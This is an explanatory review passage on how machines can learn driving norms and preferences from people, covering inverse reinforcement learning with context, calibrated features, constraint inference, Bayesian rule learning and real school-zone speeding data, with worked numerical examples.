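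In one simulation, a robot waiter heads for the kitchen, serves any guest who wants something and keeps clear of those who don't. Each extra guest multiplies the number of possible contexts but adds only one reward function. The new method's computing time per training step rose linearly with the number of guests, while that of three standard IRL methods rose exponentially. In another simulation, a supply car had to meet a marathon runner who stopped for a break and stay out of the way of one passing through. Even with a single supply point, maximum entropy IRL learned to help but got no better at staying away, while the new method learned to do both.

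Guo and colleagues give their learner the context and assume that the learner's actions do not affect it. That is reasonable for school hours or an ambulance siren, but less so for a cyclist, who may pull over because a car is close behind.

### Cues that matter only in some places

Context can also determine whether a driver should pay attention to something. In *Contextual Reliability*, Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues (2023) give the example of a car that brakes in the next lane. At a pedestrian crossing, this may be the only sign of someone hidden behind the car, so stopping is wise. Elsewhere, the other driver may just be turning left, and braking too risks a rear-end collision. A system will sometimes brake for no reason if it always uses the cue, and may hit a pedestrian if it always ignores it.

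Ghosal and colleagues point out a circular problem that even a large network faces. To learn how to use the cue, the network must already be able to distinguish the contexts, but in its training data the two contexts differ only in whether the cue is reliable.

Ghosal and colleagues have human annotators mark which features a good driver would rely on in each example from a small part of the data. A first model learns to predict these marks for the rest of the data. A second model then learns what to do, while the training procedure blanks out or scrambles the features that the first model predicts are irrelevant. Unlike separate models for each context, the second model can use all the data to learn about features that matter everywhere. In a simplified setting, Ghosal and colleagues proved that the upper bound on error in a rare context is higher for separate models, by a factor that grows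 as one over the square root of that context's share of the data. For a context that makes up a tenth of the data, the factor is around three.

They tested the idea on a standard control problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They made its speed reading unreliable in some places, so that its previous action was a useful clue there but misleading elsewhere. With annotations on 10 per cent of the data, their method scored −139.5, against −170.4 for the best alternative (higher is better). They also predicted the paths of automated vehicles in recordings released by Waymo, after deleting the road users that human labellers considered irrelevant. The error was about 5 per cent lower than with standard training. This gain is modest, but the Waymo test is more relevant to driving. It also required no list of contexts, because people could tell which vehicles mattered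 in a scene without naming the kind of scene it was.

These methods predict actions and paths, not rewards, and they treat a feature as either relevant or irrelevant. But the space beside a cyclist matters somewhat for a steady adult on a wide road and a great deal for a wobbling child.

### Keeping preference apart from salience

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, allow for such gradual changes. In their example, a robot arm in a kitchen can pass straight over the stove when the stove is off, should keep some distance as it warms up, and should keep well away when it is on high. They argue that the owner values safety over speed throughout, and that only the salience of one feature changes, meaning how much the distance to the stove matters for safety. A conventional learner would instead treat these as three tasks with three reward functions.

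A driver may give a cyclist more room than a van even if she cares equally about avoiding harm in both cases, because a van needs less space to be safe.

To keep the two things apart, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues replace each raw feature with a *calibrated feature*. This is a function, learned by a small neural network, that takes the raw feature together with everything else the robot knows about the scene and returns a new value between 0 and 1. The reward is then a weighted sum of calibrated features:

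R = θ₁φ′₁ + θ₂φ′₂ + θ₃φ′₃

Each φ′ changes with context, while the weights θ, which express how the person trades one concern against another, stay fixed. The table shows some values for the stove, calculated from the formula the researchers gave to their simulated users. Distance runs from 0 (closest) to 1 (furthest), and a higher value means the robot is respecting the stove better.

| Distance from stove | Stove off | Half heat | Full heat |
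|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the owner's weight on this feature is 2. By moving from 0.8 to 1.0, the robot gains nothing if the stove is off, 0.52 at half heat and 1.52 at full heat. A less cautious owner might have a weight of 1, which would halve these gains without changing the table. A robot that has learned the table can therefore reuse it when the owner's priorities change or another task involves the stove.

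### The questions and the loss

The robot learns calibrated features through what Forsey-Smerek and colleagues call contextual feature queries. It shows the person two scenes and asks which one better respects a particular feature. For the distance to a laptop, one scene might have an empty mug and the other a full mug dangerously close to the keyboard. The person can pick one or answer that they are equal. "Equal" is often the most informative answer. If the person gives that answer for two scenes with a cold stove, one near the stove and one far from it, the robot learns that distance doesn't matter when the stove is off.

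The model of how people answer has the same exponential form as the model of how drivers choose a speed, with two scenes in place of two speeds:

P(first scene) = exp(φ′(s₁)) / [exp(φ′(s₁)) + exp(φ′(s₂))]

Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, which measures how badly it predicted the answers. For one question the loss is

−y ln P(first) − (1 − y) ln P(second)

where y is 1 if the person chose the first scene, 0 if they chose the second and 0.5 if they called them equal. Suppose the network currently gives the first scene a value of 0.9 and the second 0.2. It then expects the person to choose the first scene with a probability of 0.67. If they do, the loss is 0.40. If they choose the second scene, it is 1.10, and training moves the two values towards the opposite order. If they answer that the scenes are equal, the loss is 0.75, and it can fall to 0.69 only if the two values become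 the same. The researchers gave "equal" answers ten times the weight of the others in this loss.

Once the robot has the calibrated features, it learns the weights θ from a second kind of question, where the person chooses which of two scenes they prefer overall. The same formula applies, with the total reward in place of a single feature.

### How well it worked

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues first tried the method with simulated users on three tabletop tasks. A robot arm carried a block, a cup or a utensil past a stove. The block's weight, the cup's fullness, the utensil's sharpness and the stove's heat varied. Each task had three features, such as the angle of the cup and its distance from the laptop. The robot received 23 numbers describing the scene but was not told which two made up the context.

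They compared it with a baseline that learns up to 50 different rewards at once and is meant to pick up the effects of context from what the rewards have in common. Both methods began with the same number of training questions, 300 in the harder test, where context affected all three features. Both then learned ten new rewards from a few preference questions per reward. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted which of two scenes the simulated user preferred. The baseline figures are for its best variant.

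| Task | Calibrated features, 5 questions | Baseline, 5 questions | Calibrated features, 10 questions | Baseline, 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 80.8% | 74.2% | 84.8% | 77.3% |
| Cup | 80.7% | 71.4% | 82.4% | 72.6% |
| Utensil | 79.3% | 75.4% | 82.3% | 77.5% |

The gains were mostly larger when context affected only one feature. The largest gain was for the stove in the block task, where calibrated features scored 80.2 per cent after five questions, compared with 65.3 per cent for the baseline. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues report that the baseline needed ten times as many preference questions to reach the same accuracy.

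These are substantial improvements, but the test suited the method. The simulated users' true rewards were weighted sums of calibrated features, which is the structure the method assumes. When context affected only one feature, the researchers also specified which one, so all the training questions could be about that feature. The five or ten questions also come on top of the 100 or 300 that both methods had already used, so the saving is much smaller for someone who wants to teach the robot one task than for someone who goes on to teach it many.

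In a separate study, twelve participants aged 22 to 65 each answered 100 questions about how far a utensil should stay from a person, depending on its sharpness, and another 100 about how far the robot's hand should stay from the stove, depending on its heat. They then inspected four unlabelled models on a screen and rated how well each captured what they wanted, on a scale from 4 to 28. The raw feature scored 12.3 on average, while the calibrated feature scored 19.4 after 25 questions, 22.3 after 50 and 22.7 after 100. The improvement from 25 to 50 questions was significant, but the next 50 added little.

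The participants wanted different things. For the utensil, six gave the same general answer, that sharper objects should stay further away, while the other six gave five different versions of it. One wanted a safety zone around the person that no utensil should enter, however blunt. For the stove, seven agreed and five had their own variations. At least one person wanted the robot to avoid the space above the stove even when it was off. Salience also varies between people, so a table learned from one owner may be wrong for another.

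Twelve people are too few to establish how common these differences are. The participants also judged pictures of what the robot had learned rather than its behaviour, and the instructions told them which circumstance to think about. The simulations showed that the robot can miss small but important regions because it picks its scenes at random. Some learned features also kept varying when the stove was off or the cup was empty, although they should have stayed constant. A car with the same fault would still slow down a little for a closed school. The method also needs someone to supply raw features that people can understand, because otherwise no one could answer questions about them.

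### What watching alone would miss

The method learns by asking people questions. The evidence for it does not show that a machine could separate preference from salience by watching people drive, and there is good reason to doubt that it could. In the simplest case, salience multiplies a feature and preference multiplies the result, so behaviour depends only on the product of the two. If a driver's preference weight on safety doubled and the salience of every safety feature halved, she would drive exactly the same way. A contextual query avoids this problem by asking about one feature in isolation, so trade-offs with other concerns do not affect the answer.

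For the same reason, the claim that preferences stay fixed while salience changes is partly a choice of description. A driver taking an injured passenger to hospital will accept smaller gaps and higher speeds. One could explain this by a new preference for speed or by the greater salience of delay, and her driving would look the same either way. The distinction is useful if it helps a machine apply what it has learned to new tasks, as it did in the simulations.

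Another advantage of questions over recordings is that the researcher can construct scenes that almost never occur. In recorded traffic, open schools and children on the pavement nearly always appear together, so it is hard to tell which of them drivers respond to. A researcher can show a driver an open school with an empty pavement and a closed school with a crowd of children outside. The driver can say which scene looks worse even if she can't state the rule she follows.

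But answers to questions may reflect what a driver approves of more than what she does. Each set of 100 questions also took participants roughly eight to ten minutes, which is acceptable for one feature of a kitchen robot but a lot to ask for every feature of every road. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that their framework could learn rewards from demonstrations instead of preference questions. The calibrated features would still come from questions. A car might, for example, ask people what makes a gap beside a cyclist safe, and watch them drive to learn how long they will wait for one.

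### The thing nobody recorded

All these methods need a record of whatever makes the context matter. Suppose a car's map shows where the schools are but not when they are open, and that the school is open on a quarter of the recorded drives past it. With the same invented shares as before, 65 per cent of drivers on that street choose 50 km/h. The learner will estimate that schools shift the reward by 0.77 instead of 2.77, and will predict that 65 per cent of drivers choose 50 km/h both at eight on a Monday morning and at midnight on a Sunday. Separate rewards, shifting weights and calibrated features would all fail in this way, because the recorded context is the same at both times.

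Ziebart and colleagues recognised in their follow-up that people may act on information the learner cannot observe. A driver may slow down because of something visible that the log omits, such as a child looking at a phone, or because she remembers that the school is holding a fair that Saturday.

A learner can avoid relying on a fixed list of features by working directly from raw data such as camera images. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, point out that this takes a very large and varied set of demonstrations, because many different functions of the data would explain the same behaviour. For example, if a person carries a cup around a laptop, the robot might conclude that the person likes curved paths. Bobu and colleagues propose that a robot should instead detect when its features are incomplete and ask a person to teach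 it the missing one. To teach it about the laptop, the person places the robot's hand directly above the laptop and then moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. Volunteers were able to teach features this way in a simulated study. Bobu and colleagues expected that features like slowing down near objects might be harder to teach with this method. A driver's caution outside a school is a feature of that kind.

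## How can a learner separate shared norms from personal preferences?

Ziebart and colleagues' taxi model gave 25 drivers a single set of weights, although some were surely in more of a hurry than others. Suppose one driver is usually late for work and would give up a lot to save a minute, while another is retired and in no hurry. They drive at different speeds on an open road because their rewards differ. But both wait behind a cyclist until they can pass leaving a metre and a half of space, and both pull over for an ambulance.

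Although the two drivers want different things, a shared norm explains their waiting more naturally than a difference in how much they care about cyclists. A learner that fits separate weights to each driver could predict both well, but it would conclude that the hurried driver cares far more about cyclists. It would need a very large weight on passing distance to explain why that driver waits, whereas a small weight would explain the retired driver, who loses little by waiting.

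This distinction matters for a car that has to act on what it has learned. If its passenger is late, the car should hurry for her but still follow the norm about cyclists. It can also predict that a driver it has never seen before will follow the norm, but it has no reason to assume he is in a hurry just because the last driver was.

### Concern for others as an angle

Drivers also differ in how much they care about each other. Psychologists describe this with *social value orientation* (SVO), which measures how a person weighs her own rewards against someone else's. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, wrote it as an angle φ and built it into a driver's reward:

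total = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other driver's reward

A driver's angle describes how she weighs her own reward against the other driver's. At 0° she is egoistic and counts only her own reward. At 45° she is prosocial and counts both equally, and at 90° she is altruistic and counts only the other driver's. At −45° she is competitive and counts the other driver's loss as her own gain.

Suppose a driver on a motorway could brake to let another car merge. Braking would lower her reward by 2 units and raise the other driver's by 3 (the figures are invented). At 0° she counts only her own reward, so braking is worth −2 to her and she keeps going. At 45° she gives both rewards a weight of 0.71, so braking is worth 0.71 × (−2) + 0.71 × 3 = 0.71 and she brakes. She switches to braking at just under 34°.

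Schwarting and colleagues first used IRL to learn the ordinary rewards of driving from recordings of a US highway. To estimate a driver's angle, they predicted what she would do at various angles, assuming that every driver responds as well as possible to the others. The most likely angle was the one whose prediction best matched what she did. They tested the method on 92 merges by comparing predicted positions with real ones.

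| Model of the drivers | Squared error, relative to the first model |
|---|---|
| Each treats the others as obstacles that stay in their lanes | 1.00 |
| They respond to each other, and all are egoistic | 0.947 |
| They respond to each other, with the best fixed angle for each merge | 0.821 |
| They respond to each other, with angles re-estimated during the merge | 0.753 |

The researchers report that SVO cut prediction error by 25 per cent, but about five points of that came from letting the drivers respond to each other, which doesn't require SVO. Compared with the egoistic version, the SVO angle reduced the error by about 20 per cent, which is still a good improvement from a single number.

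The angle evidently reflects a driver's situation as well as her character. In one merge, the driver already on the highway seemed egoistic at first, became more prosocial a few seconds later as she dropped back to open a gap, and turned egoistic again once the other car was in. Merging drivers were also more competitive than the rest, although most people who use a highway merge at one point in a trip and not at others. A driver who lets one car in and then closes up may simply be following a norm that each driver lets one car in.

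Zhou, Peng and Ma (2025), in *SocialTraj*, assume that the angle stays constant during a short interaction, but update their estimate of it as new data arrive. They found that feeding this estimate into a model that generates possible future paths made predictions more accurate.

A learner can estimate the angle only when drivers get in each other's way, because a driver alone on the road reveals nothing about her concern for others. In one of Schwarting and colleagues' simulations, the other car had a true angle of 80°. The estimate was poor until the two cars had to negotiate the merge, then quickly became accurate, and became less accurate afterwards.

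### Limits inferred from what nobody does

A learner can identify norms that drivers share by looking for tempting actions that none of them take. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a known reward function and use the maximum entropy model to predict how people would behave without constraints. They then look for predicted behaviour that is missing from the recordings.

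Suppose the model without a limit gives a 10 per cent probability that a driver will pass a cyclist with less than a metre to spare. In 100 recorded passes, nobody does. (These figures are invented too.) The chance of this happening without a limit is 0.9 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 1 in 37,600. If a limit rules out close passes, the wider ones share all the probability between them, and each becomes 1/0.9 times as likely. Over 100 passes, adding the limit therefore multiplies the likelihood of the data by

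(1/0.9)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37,600

With only ten passes the factor would be 2.9, which is weak evidence.

A missing behaviour is also weak evidence of a norm if few people would have wanted to do it anyway. If the model gave close passes a probability of 0.1 per cent, their absence from 100 recordings would raise the likelihood by only a tenth. In Scobee and Sastry's simulated grid, travellers went from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. Their method never identified one forbidden move, a diagonal step up and to the left, because hardly anyone heading for the bottom right would have wanted to make it.

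For the same reason, the hurried driver provides much better evidence of a norm than the retired one. Suppose that without a limit the hurried driver would pass too close 20 per cent of the time and the retired driver 2 per cent. If each makes 50 passes and none is too close, the hurried driver's record favours the limit by about 70,000 to 1, and the retired driver's by less than 3 to 1. A learner that averaged the two drivers would lose some of this information.

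Likelihood alone always favours stricter limits. If the closest of the 100 passes left 1.12 metres, a limit of 1.12 metres fits the data better than a limit of one metre, and forbidding everything except the recorded manoeuvres would fit best. Scobee and Sastry therefore consider only simple limits, each forbidding one place, action or feature. At each step they add the limit that removes the most probability without excluding anything a person did, and they stop when the fit barely improves. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another approach, which subtracts a penalty for the number of limits. Both approaches require someone to choose how much the fit must improve to justify adding a limit.

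Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. It detected the obstacle from their paths, but marked only some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three others. The researchers knew how people would walk without the obstacle because they had first recorded people crossing the empty floor. Nobody can go back and record the drivers before they learned how to treat cyclists. A learner might instead use the way the drivers pass parked vans, but then the 10 per cent in the calculation would be partly a guess.

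A learner may correctly infer a limit on behaviour that is not a norm. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because its engine is too weak. Their method treats the two limits alike. Drivers may all stay within a limit because of physics, the police or each other's expectations, and the same behaviour is missing from the observations in all three cases.

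### When somebody crosses the line

Suppose one of the 100 drivers passes the cyclist at 90 centimetres. This is impossible under a hard limit of one metre, so the likelihood of the model with that limit falls from 37,600 times that of the unlimited model to zero. The learner must drop the limit or loosen it to 90 centimetres. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method needs demonstrations with no violations. Such demonstrations are hard to get from traffic, since most of the vehicles Maierhofer and colleagues checked broke at least one motorway rule.

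A soft limit makes close passes rarer without making them impossible. If it reduces them from 10 per cent of passes to 1 per cent, a record of 99 wide passes and one close one is about 1,250 times as likely with the limit as without it. The record is therefore still strong evidence for a norm, despite one careless or desperate driver. *Learning soft constraints from constrained expert demonstrations* addresses how to learn such limits, whereas earlier work had mostly learned hard constraints.

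A soft limit on close passes is hard to distinguish from an ordinary dislike of them, because both make close passes rare. If the same limit improves predictions for drivers who otherwise want different things, that suggests a norm. To use this evidence, a learner has to infer the limits and the differences between drivers together.

### Sorting people and finding limits together

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, propose MOCI, a method for separating shared norms from personal preferences. It assumes that the recordings come from a few types of people, each with its own reward weights, and that all of them obey the same hard limits. It does not need labels showing which recording belongs to which type.

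MOCI starts with a guess at each type's weights and no limits. It first calculates how likely each trip is to have come from each type. If two types are equally common, a trip that is four times as likely under the "hurried" weights as under the "patient" ones counts 80 per cent towards the hurried type. MOCI then adjusts each type's weights with maximum entropy IRL, counting each trip in proportion to its share in that type. Next, it searches for shared limits among the places that nobody visited. It tests a ban on each place, keeps the ban that most improves the fit across all the types, and continues until the improvement becomes too small. It then repeats the whole process with the new weights and limits.

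The researchers tested MOCI on a six-by-six grid with grass, rocks, water and plain ground. Two kinds of simulated traveller crossed between opposite corners. One kind liked grass, the other liked rocks, and neither could enter the water. MOCI received ten trips by each kind, shuffled together without labels. It inferred that one group favoured grass and the other rocks, and that the water was forbidden.

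MOCI also marked several safe squares as limits because no traveller had gone there. One was a plain square near the top right, which travellers had no reason to visit because it wasn't on a short route and had nothing they liked. A learner watching traffic could make the same mistake about a side street that leads nowhere useful. Over 50 repetitions of the experiment, about 13 per cent of the squares that MOCI marked were false alarms on average, and it found about 95 per cent of the real limits.

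Shah and colleagues report an error of 0.027 in the recovered limits on a smaller grid, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. Sorting people into types seems to explain little of this improvement. When the researchers set MOCI to assume a single type, its error was 0.0267, compared with 0.0233 for two types, a difference much smaller than the variation between repetitions. Separating the types fit the trips slightly better, and it is necessary for learning what each group wants, but this experiment gives little reason to think that it helps much in finding what the groups share. Sorting might matter more where one group is strongly tempted to cross a limit and the other isn't, as with the two drivers and the cyclist.

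MOCI also requires the number of types as an input, and it handles only hard limits. Shah and colleagues first illustrate their problem with the example of aggressive and cautious drivers who are all subject to speed limits, but they later say that MOCI cannot learn a speed limit that people occasionally break.

### Imagining the better option

The fact that people never go somewhere is weak evidence of a limit, but it is stronger evidence if going there would have helped them. In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) use this to learn limits without recording anyone who breaks them. That would be a great advantage in driving, where nobody wants to stage dangerous passes to teach a car what to avoid.

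Their method first learns from the recordings how the vehicle or robot responds to its controls. It then takes a short stretch of what the expert did, changes the controls slightly at random and simulates the result. If the altered version earns more reward than the expert did, counting an estimate of the reward still to come, the method treats it as forbidden, because it assumes the expert would have done better if she could have without breaking a limit. For example, the simulation might show that a driver could have saved eight seconds by passing the cyclist at once with half a metre to spare. The learner then infers that something ruled this out. It would not infer that a pointless detour was forbidden, because the detour would have earned her less.

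A second part of the method uses the recorded paths. Where a limit holds a path back, a small step across the limit would increase the reward, but away from any limit, no small change should increase it. The method adjusts its estimate of the limits until the recorded paths nearly meet these conditions.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method in four simulated mazes with hidden obstacles. They scored each learned map by dividing the area forbidden on both the learned and the true map by the area forbidden on either. Their method averaged 0.707, where 1 is perfect, and the main alternative averaged 0.425, even though the alternative also had data that could include violations. In five harder tasks with simulated robots, their method produced 35 to 97 per cent fewer violations than the same alternative.

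These are strong results for mazes and robots, but the method hasn't been shown to work in traffic, where its central assumption is less likely to hold. The proof assumes that the expert behaves as well as possible within the limits. A driver who waits because she didn't notice a gap would appear to be obeying a rule against using it. The main version also requires the reward to be known in advance. If a learner underestimates how much the retired driver enjoys going slowly, it will wrongly infer that the faster options he passes up are forbidden.

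### DRIVE and its violation rate of zero

In *DRIVE*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) use drone recordings of real traffic at intersections, on motorways and at roundabouts. Their system learns a penalty for every small change in a car's position, speed and surroundings, which is low for changes that human drivers often make and high for unusual ones. A planner then looks for a fast route that keeps the learned penalty below a threshold of 0.05. The researchers report that DRIVE violated the soft constraints 0.0 per cent of the time.

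The violation rate measures how often the learned cost exceeds the threshold, which the planner is told to prevent. It therefore shows that the planner keeps to the learned constraint, not that the constraint matches what drivers expect of each other. If the system had learned that tailgating was fine, a planner that tailgated constantly could still have a violation rate of 0.0 per cent.

All four planning methods scored 0.00 per cent on the set of intersection recordings that supplied the training data, so the measure could not distinguish DRIVE from the other methods. On a second set, scores ranged from 0.00 per cent for beam search, a conventional planning technique, to 0.08 per cent for the convex planner that DRIVE uses.

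The results were worse for a constraint that the researchers had written by hand, which required at least ten metres between the car and the vehicle in front. The paper labels this a collision constraint. Its violation rate was 4.70 per cent in the roundabout recordings and 4.58 per cent on the motorway, while the rate for the learned constraint was again 0.00 per cent in both. A better test of the learned constraint would be to apply it to new recordings of both ordinary driving and driving that other people had complained about, and check whether it penalised the second kind more.

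DRIVE also learns a single cost function from all drivers together. If most of the recorded drivers happened to be in a hurry, the learned constraint will partly reflect their hurry.

### Norms as rules

A learner can also treat a norm as a rule that someone could put into words, and compare possible rules with what people do. Suppose it is considering two rules for the street by the school, "always slow down" and "slow down when children are there". It has seen ten drivers slow down, and children were present every time. The second rule predicts this. Under the first, drivers would also slow down when no children were there. If half of the times drivers slowed down were like that, the chance of children being present all ten times would be (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

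So ten examples favour the narrow rule by 1,024 to 1. A learner that first thought the broad rule 100 times more plausible would still end up favouring the narrow one by about ten to one. This is Bayesian learning, which multiplies the prior belief in each rule by how well that rule predicts the evidence.

The result depends on how the examples were collected. If someone filmed the street only at half past eight on school days, both rules would predict children in every recording, so the ten examples would not favour either.

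*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) argues that people learn moral rules in much this way. It uses the "size principle" from research on how children learn words. Under this principle, examples that fit both a narrow and a broad possibility support the narrow one more strongly, because the broad one would have allowed many other examples that never appeared. The stricter limit on passing distance fit better for the same reason.

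Nichols and colleagues use the principle to explain why people often think it is worse to cause harm than to let it happen. In some of their experiments, described in the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), participants saw examples of someone breaking a rule by doing something that caused a certain outcome. They applied the rule to other actions and other outcomes, but not to people who failed to prevent the outcome. Similarly, someone who sees a driver scolded for pulling out in front of an ambulance might learn not to pull out, without learning that drivers must also move aside.

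The size principle cannot be the whole explanation, because people need so few examples. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that participants in the earlier study needed only a single violation to infer that a rule covered only actions. In the school example, seeing a driver slow down once would favour the narrow rule by just two to one. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn a bias towards rules about actions, rather than being born with it. Most of the rules people encounter are about actions, so they come to expect the next one to be too. A machine that had already learned the norms of several cities could similarly use what it had learned to infer the norms of a new one from few examples.

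Nichols's later book, *Rational rules*, also offers an account of how people come to believe that whatever is not forbidden is allowed. By contrast, constraint inference tends to treat whatever nobody has done as forbidden, unless a researcher restricts it.

### Assuming that others share the norms

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes software agents that learn norms by watching a whole group. Each agent assumes that the others pursue their own interests but all follow the same norms. When another agent acts against its own interest, the observer treats this as evidence of a norm and combines it with evidence from everyone else it watches. The hurried driver and the retired driver would both contribute evidence to a single belief about how to treat cyclists, and their different speeds elsewhere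 would not weaken that belief.

They tested this in a simulated world where agents eat apples for reward. The apples grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirty. Three experienced agents followed five norms. Some were prohibitions, such as not taking apples from another agent's territory. Others were obligations for particular roles. For example, a cleaner had to clean the river within 20 time steps once it was more than 30 per cent polluted.

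The learner started with a list of 68 possible norms and gave each a low probability. At every step, it calculated how likely the other agents' actions would be if a given norm were in force, and updated that norm's probability. When an agent walked around a neighbour's apples that it could have eaten, the learner raised the probability of the territory norm.

After 300 steps, the learner had identified 83 per cent of the active norms on average. Methods without such a model of norms need millions of steps, according to Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan. But only 32 per cent of the norms the learner inferred were actually active. As it observed for longer, it found more of the active norms but also inferred more false ones. A quarter of the way through, it had found only 25 per cent of the active norms, but 47 per cent of its inferences were correct.

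Some of the false norms were nearly harmless variations on real ones, such as a duty to clean the river at 40 per cent pollution as well as at 30. The learner updated its belief in each norm separately, so it did not account for one norm explaining the evidence for another.

Others were what the researchers call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". The learner decided, for instance, that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 per cent polluted. Nobody had ever moved under those conditions, but only because the cleaner never let the river get that dirty. This resembles MOCI's mistake with the empty squares. A learner on a street with no night traffic might likewise conclude that driving there after midnight is forbidden.

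The learner made the opposite mistake with a norm that was hard to follow. Farmers were supposed to pay the cleaner in apples, but they had to chase the cleaner to do it. They often failed, and after 300 steps the learner's belief in the norm averaged only 0.4. A driver who wants to make way for an ambulance but is boxed in by parked cars would mislead a learner in the same way. To avoid this mistake, a learner needs to estimate what people were able to do before inferring their intentions.

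Learners that assume norms exist can also create them. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three learners together with no experienced agents, the learners watched each other, tried out possible norms and eventually agreed on some, many of which served no purpose. A fleet of automated cars that learned mainly from each other could similarly develop habits that no human driver had followed.

### Combining written and learned norms

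Many norms are already written down, so a learner doesn't have to discover them all by observation. *HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) combines two sets of norms. The first contains safety and legal rules that engineers write by hand. The system can never break these, because HAVA replaces any unlawful action it chooses with the closest lawful one. The second contains social norms learned from data, which the system can break but is penalised for breaking.

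The penalty for breaking a norm works through the car's reputation, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its reward for making progress. A car with a reputation of 0.5 therefore earns half the full reward for each metre it covers. A serious breach reduces the reputation to zero, and it recovers only as the car behaves well. The designers choose how long full recovery takes. Breaking a norm may be worth the gain if recovery is quick, but good behaviour earns more if recovery is slow.

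Varys and colleagues tested HAVA in a traffic simulator. A car had to cross a busy junction as fast as it could while giving way to a vehicle with priority. The written rules covered priority and a 50 km/h speed limit, and the learned norms covered how fast people drive at each point and how sharply they speed up and slow down. The researchers also removed each set of norms in turn to see what it contributed.

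| Driver | Approximate time to cross |
|---|---|
| Simulated humans | 21.7 to 22.5 seconds |
| HAVA, reputation recovers in 4.5 seconds | 22.5 seconds |
| HAVA, reputation recovers in 1.5 seconds or less | 20 seconds |
| Learned norms only | 16 seconds |
| Written rules only | 15 seconds |

With only the written rules, the car stayed within the law but accelerated aggressively to avoid stopping. With only the learned norms, it pulled away like a human and broke the speed limit, as some of the humans did, but then drove through the junction without giving way. With the full system and slow recovery, it waited its turn, and a statistical test found no significant difference between its driving and the humans' driving.

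The experiment gives reasonable support for combining learned norms with written rules, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. The "human" drivers were simulated with the same driving model that enforced the safety rules, using different top speeds and rates of acceleration. The researchers also tried several recovery times and kept the one that matched these drivers. The car with only learned norms ran the junction because breaking those norms carried only a penalty, and the time saved was worth more. It did not learn this from its data, since the simulated humans all stopped. A stronger penalty for dangerous breaches might have prevented this without any written rules, but someone would have had to decide which breaches were dangerous.

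HAVA also does little to separate shared norms from personal habits. Each norm it learns is a range of speeds between a predicted minimum and maximum, and Varys and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot distinguish social from antisocial driving when both are lawful and appear in the data. If a few hurried drivers always race up to the junction and brake hard, their habit can widen the range for everyone. The researchers suggest accounting for how often each behaviour occurs, which would at least reduce the influence of a small minority.

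HAVA always puts written rules ahead of learned norms, which causes trouble when breaking a written rule is the right thing to do. For example, a car at a red light may have to move forward to let an ambulance pass. Even if the car had learned from thousands of drivers that people do this, HAVA would keep the car stopped unless an engineer had written in an exception.

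## What do drivers actually do near schools, cyclists and ambulances?

Most of the drivers in the calculations so far were invented. Road-safety researchers have spent years recording real drivers with GPS units, covert speed checks and distance sensors on bicycles. Their aim was to prevent crashes, but a machine that learned from traffic would receive much the same data.

### Slower past the school, but still over the limit

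School zones in and around Canberra have a limit of 40 km/h from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. on school days, and the limit there is usually 50 or 60 km/h at other times. *Vehicle speeds through school zones in the Australian Capital Territory (ACT)* (Thompson, Elsegood and Ponte, 2025) analyses government speed surveys from roads near 59 schools.

| | School zone on | Weekday, zone off | Weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
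| Average speed | 37.3 km/h | 46.0 km/h | 46.6 km/h |
| Vehicles over the limit in force | 36.4% | 19.9% | 21.9% |

Drivers slow down a good deal when a school zone is in force. At these average speeds, they take about 3.7 seconds longer to travel 200 metres. But they are nearly twice as likely to be speeding, because the limit falls by 10 or 20 km/h while their average speed falls by less than 9 km/h.

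A learner could infer opposite priorities from this table, depending on its features. If it uses speed, it will infer that drivers put more weight on going slowly when a school is open. If it uses only whether a car is over the limit, it will infer that drivers mind speeding less when the school is open, because the log-odds of speeding rise from −1.39 to −0.56. A car that used this second result would give the limit less weight when children are around.

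Drivers also went faster through school zones on roads with a usual limit of 60 km/h (39.6 km/h on average, against 35.8 where it was 50). They had to slow down by more on those roads, so their higher speed may not mean they were less concerned for the children.

*Capturing speeding behaviour in school zones using GPS technology* (Ellison, Greaves and Daniels, 2013) followed 147 Sydney drivers for five weeks. They exceeded the limit for 23 per cent of the distance they drove in school zones, a higher share than on main urban roads or residential streets. A few exceeded it for as much as half the distance. An earlier paper on the research, *Speeding Behaviour in School Zones* (2011), reports that all 147 exceeded the limit at some point. A learning algorithm that looks only for hard limits would therefore have to conclude that the 40 km/h school-zone limit isn't one.

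Faulks, Irwin and Chekaluk (2011) found much more speeding when they measured speeds covertly for *Factors affecting speeding in 40 km/h school zones in New South Wales*. In the morning, 70.0 per cent of vehicles entered the zones too fast and 47.6 per cent left too fast. In the afternoon, 78.8 per cent entered too fast and 75.4 per cent left too fast. Part of the gap between these results and the Sydney ones comes from what the researchers counted. A driver who enters at 50 km/h and brakes over the next 30 metres counts as a speeder at the entrance, but adds only 30 metres to the speeding distance in a GPS record. A learner with a single camera at the entrance would not record the braking.

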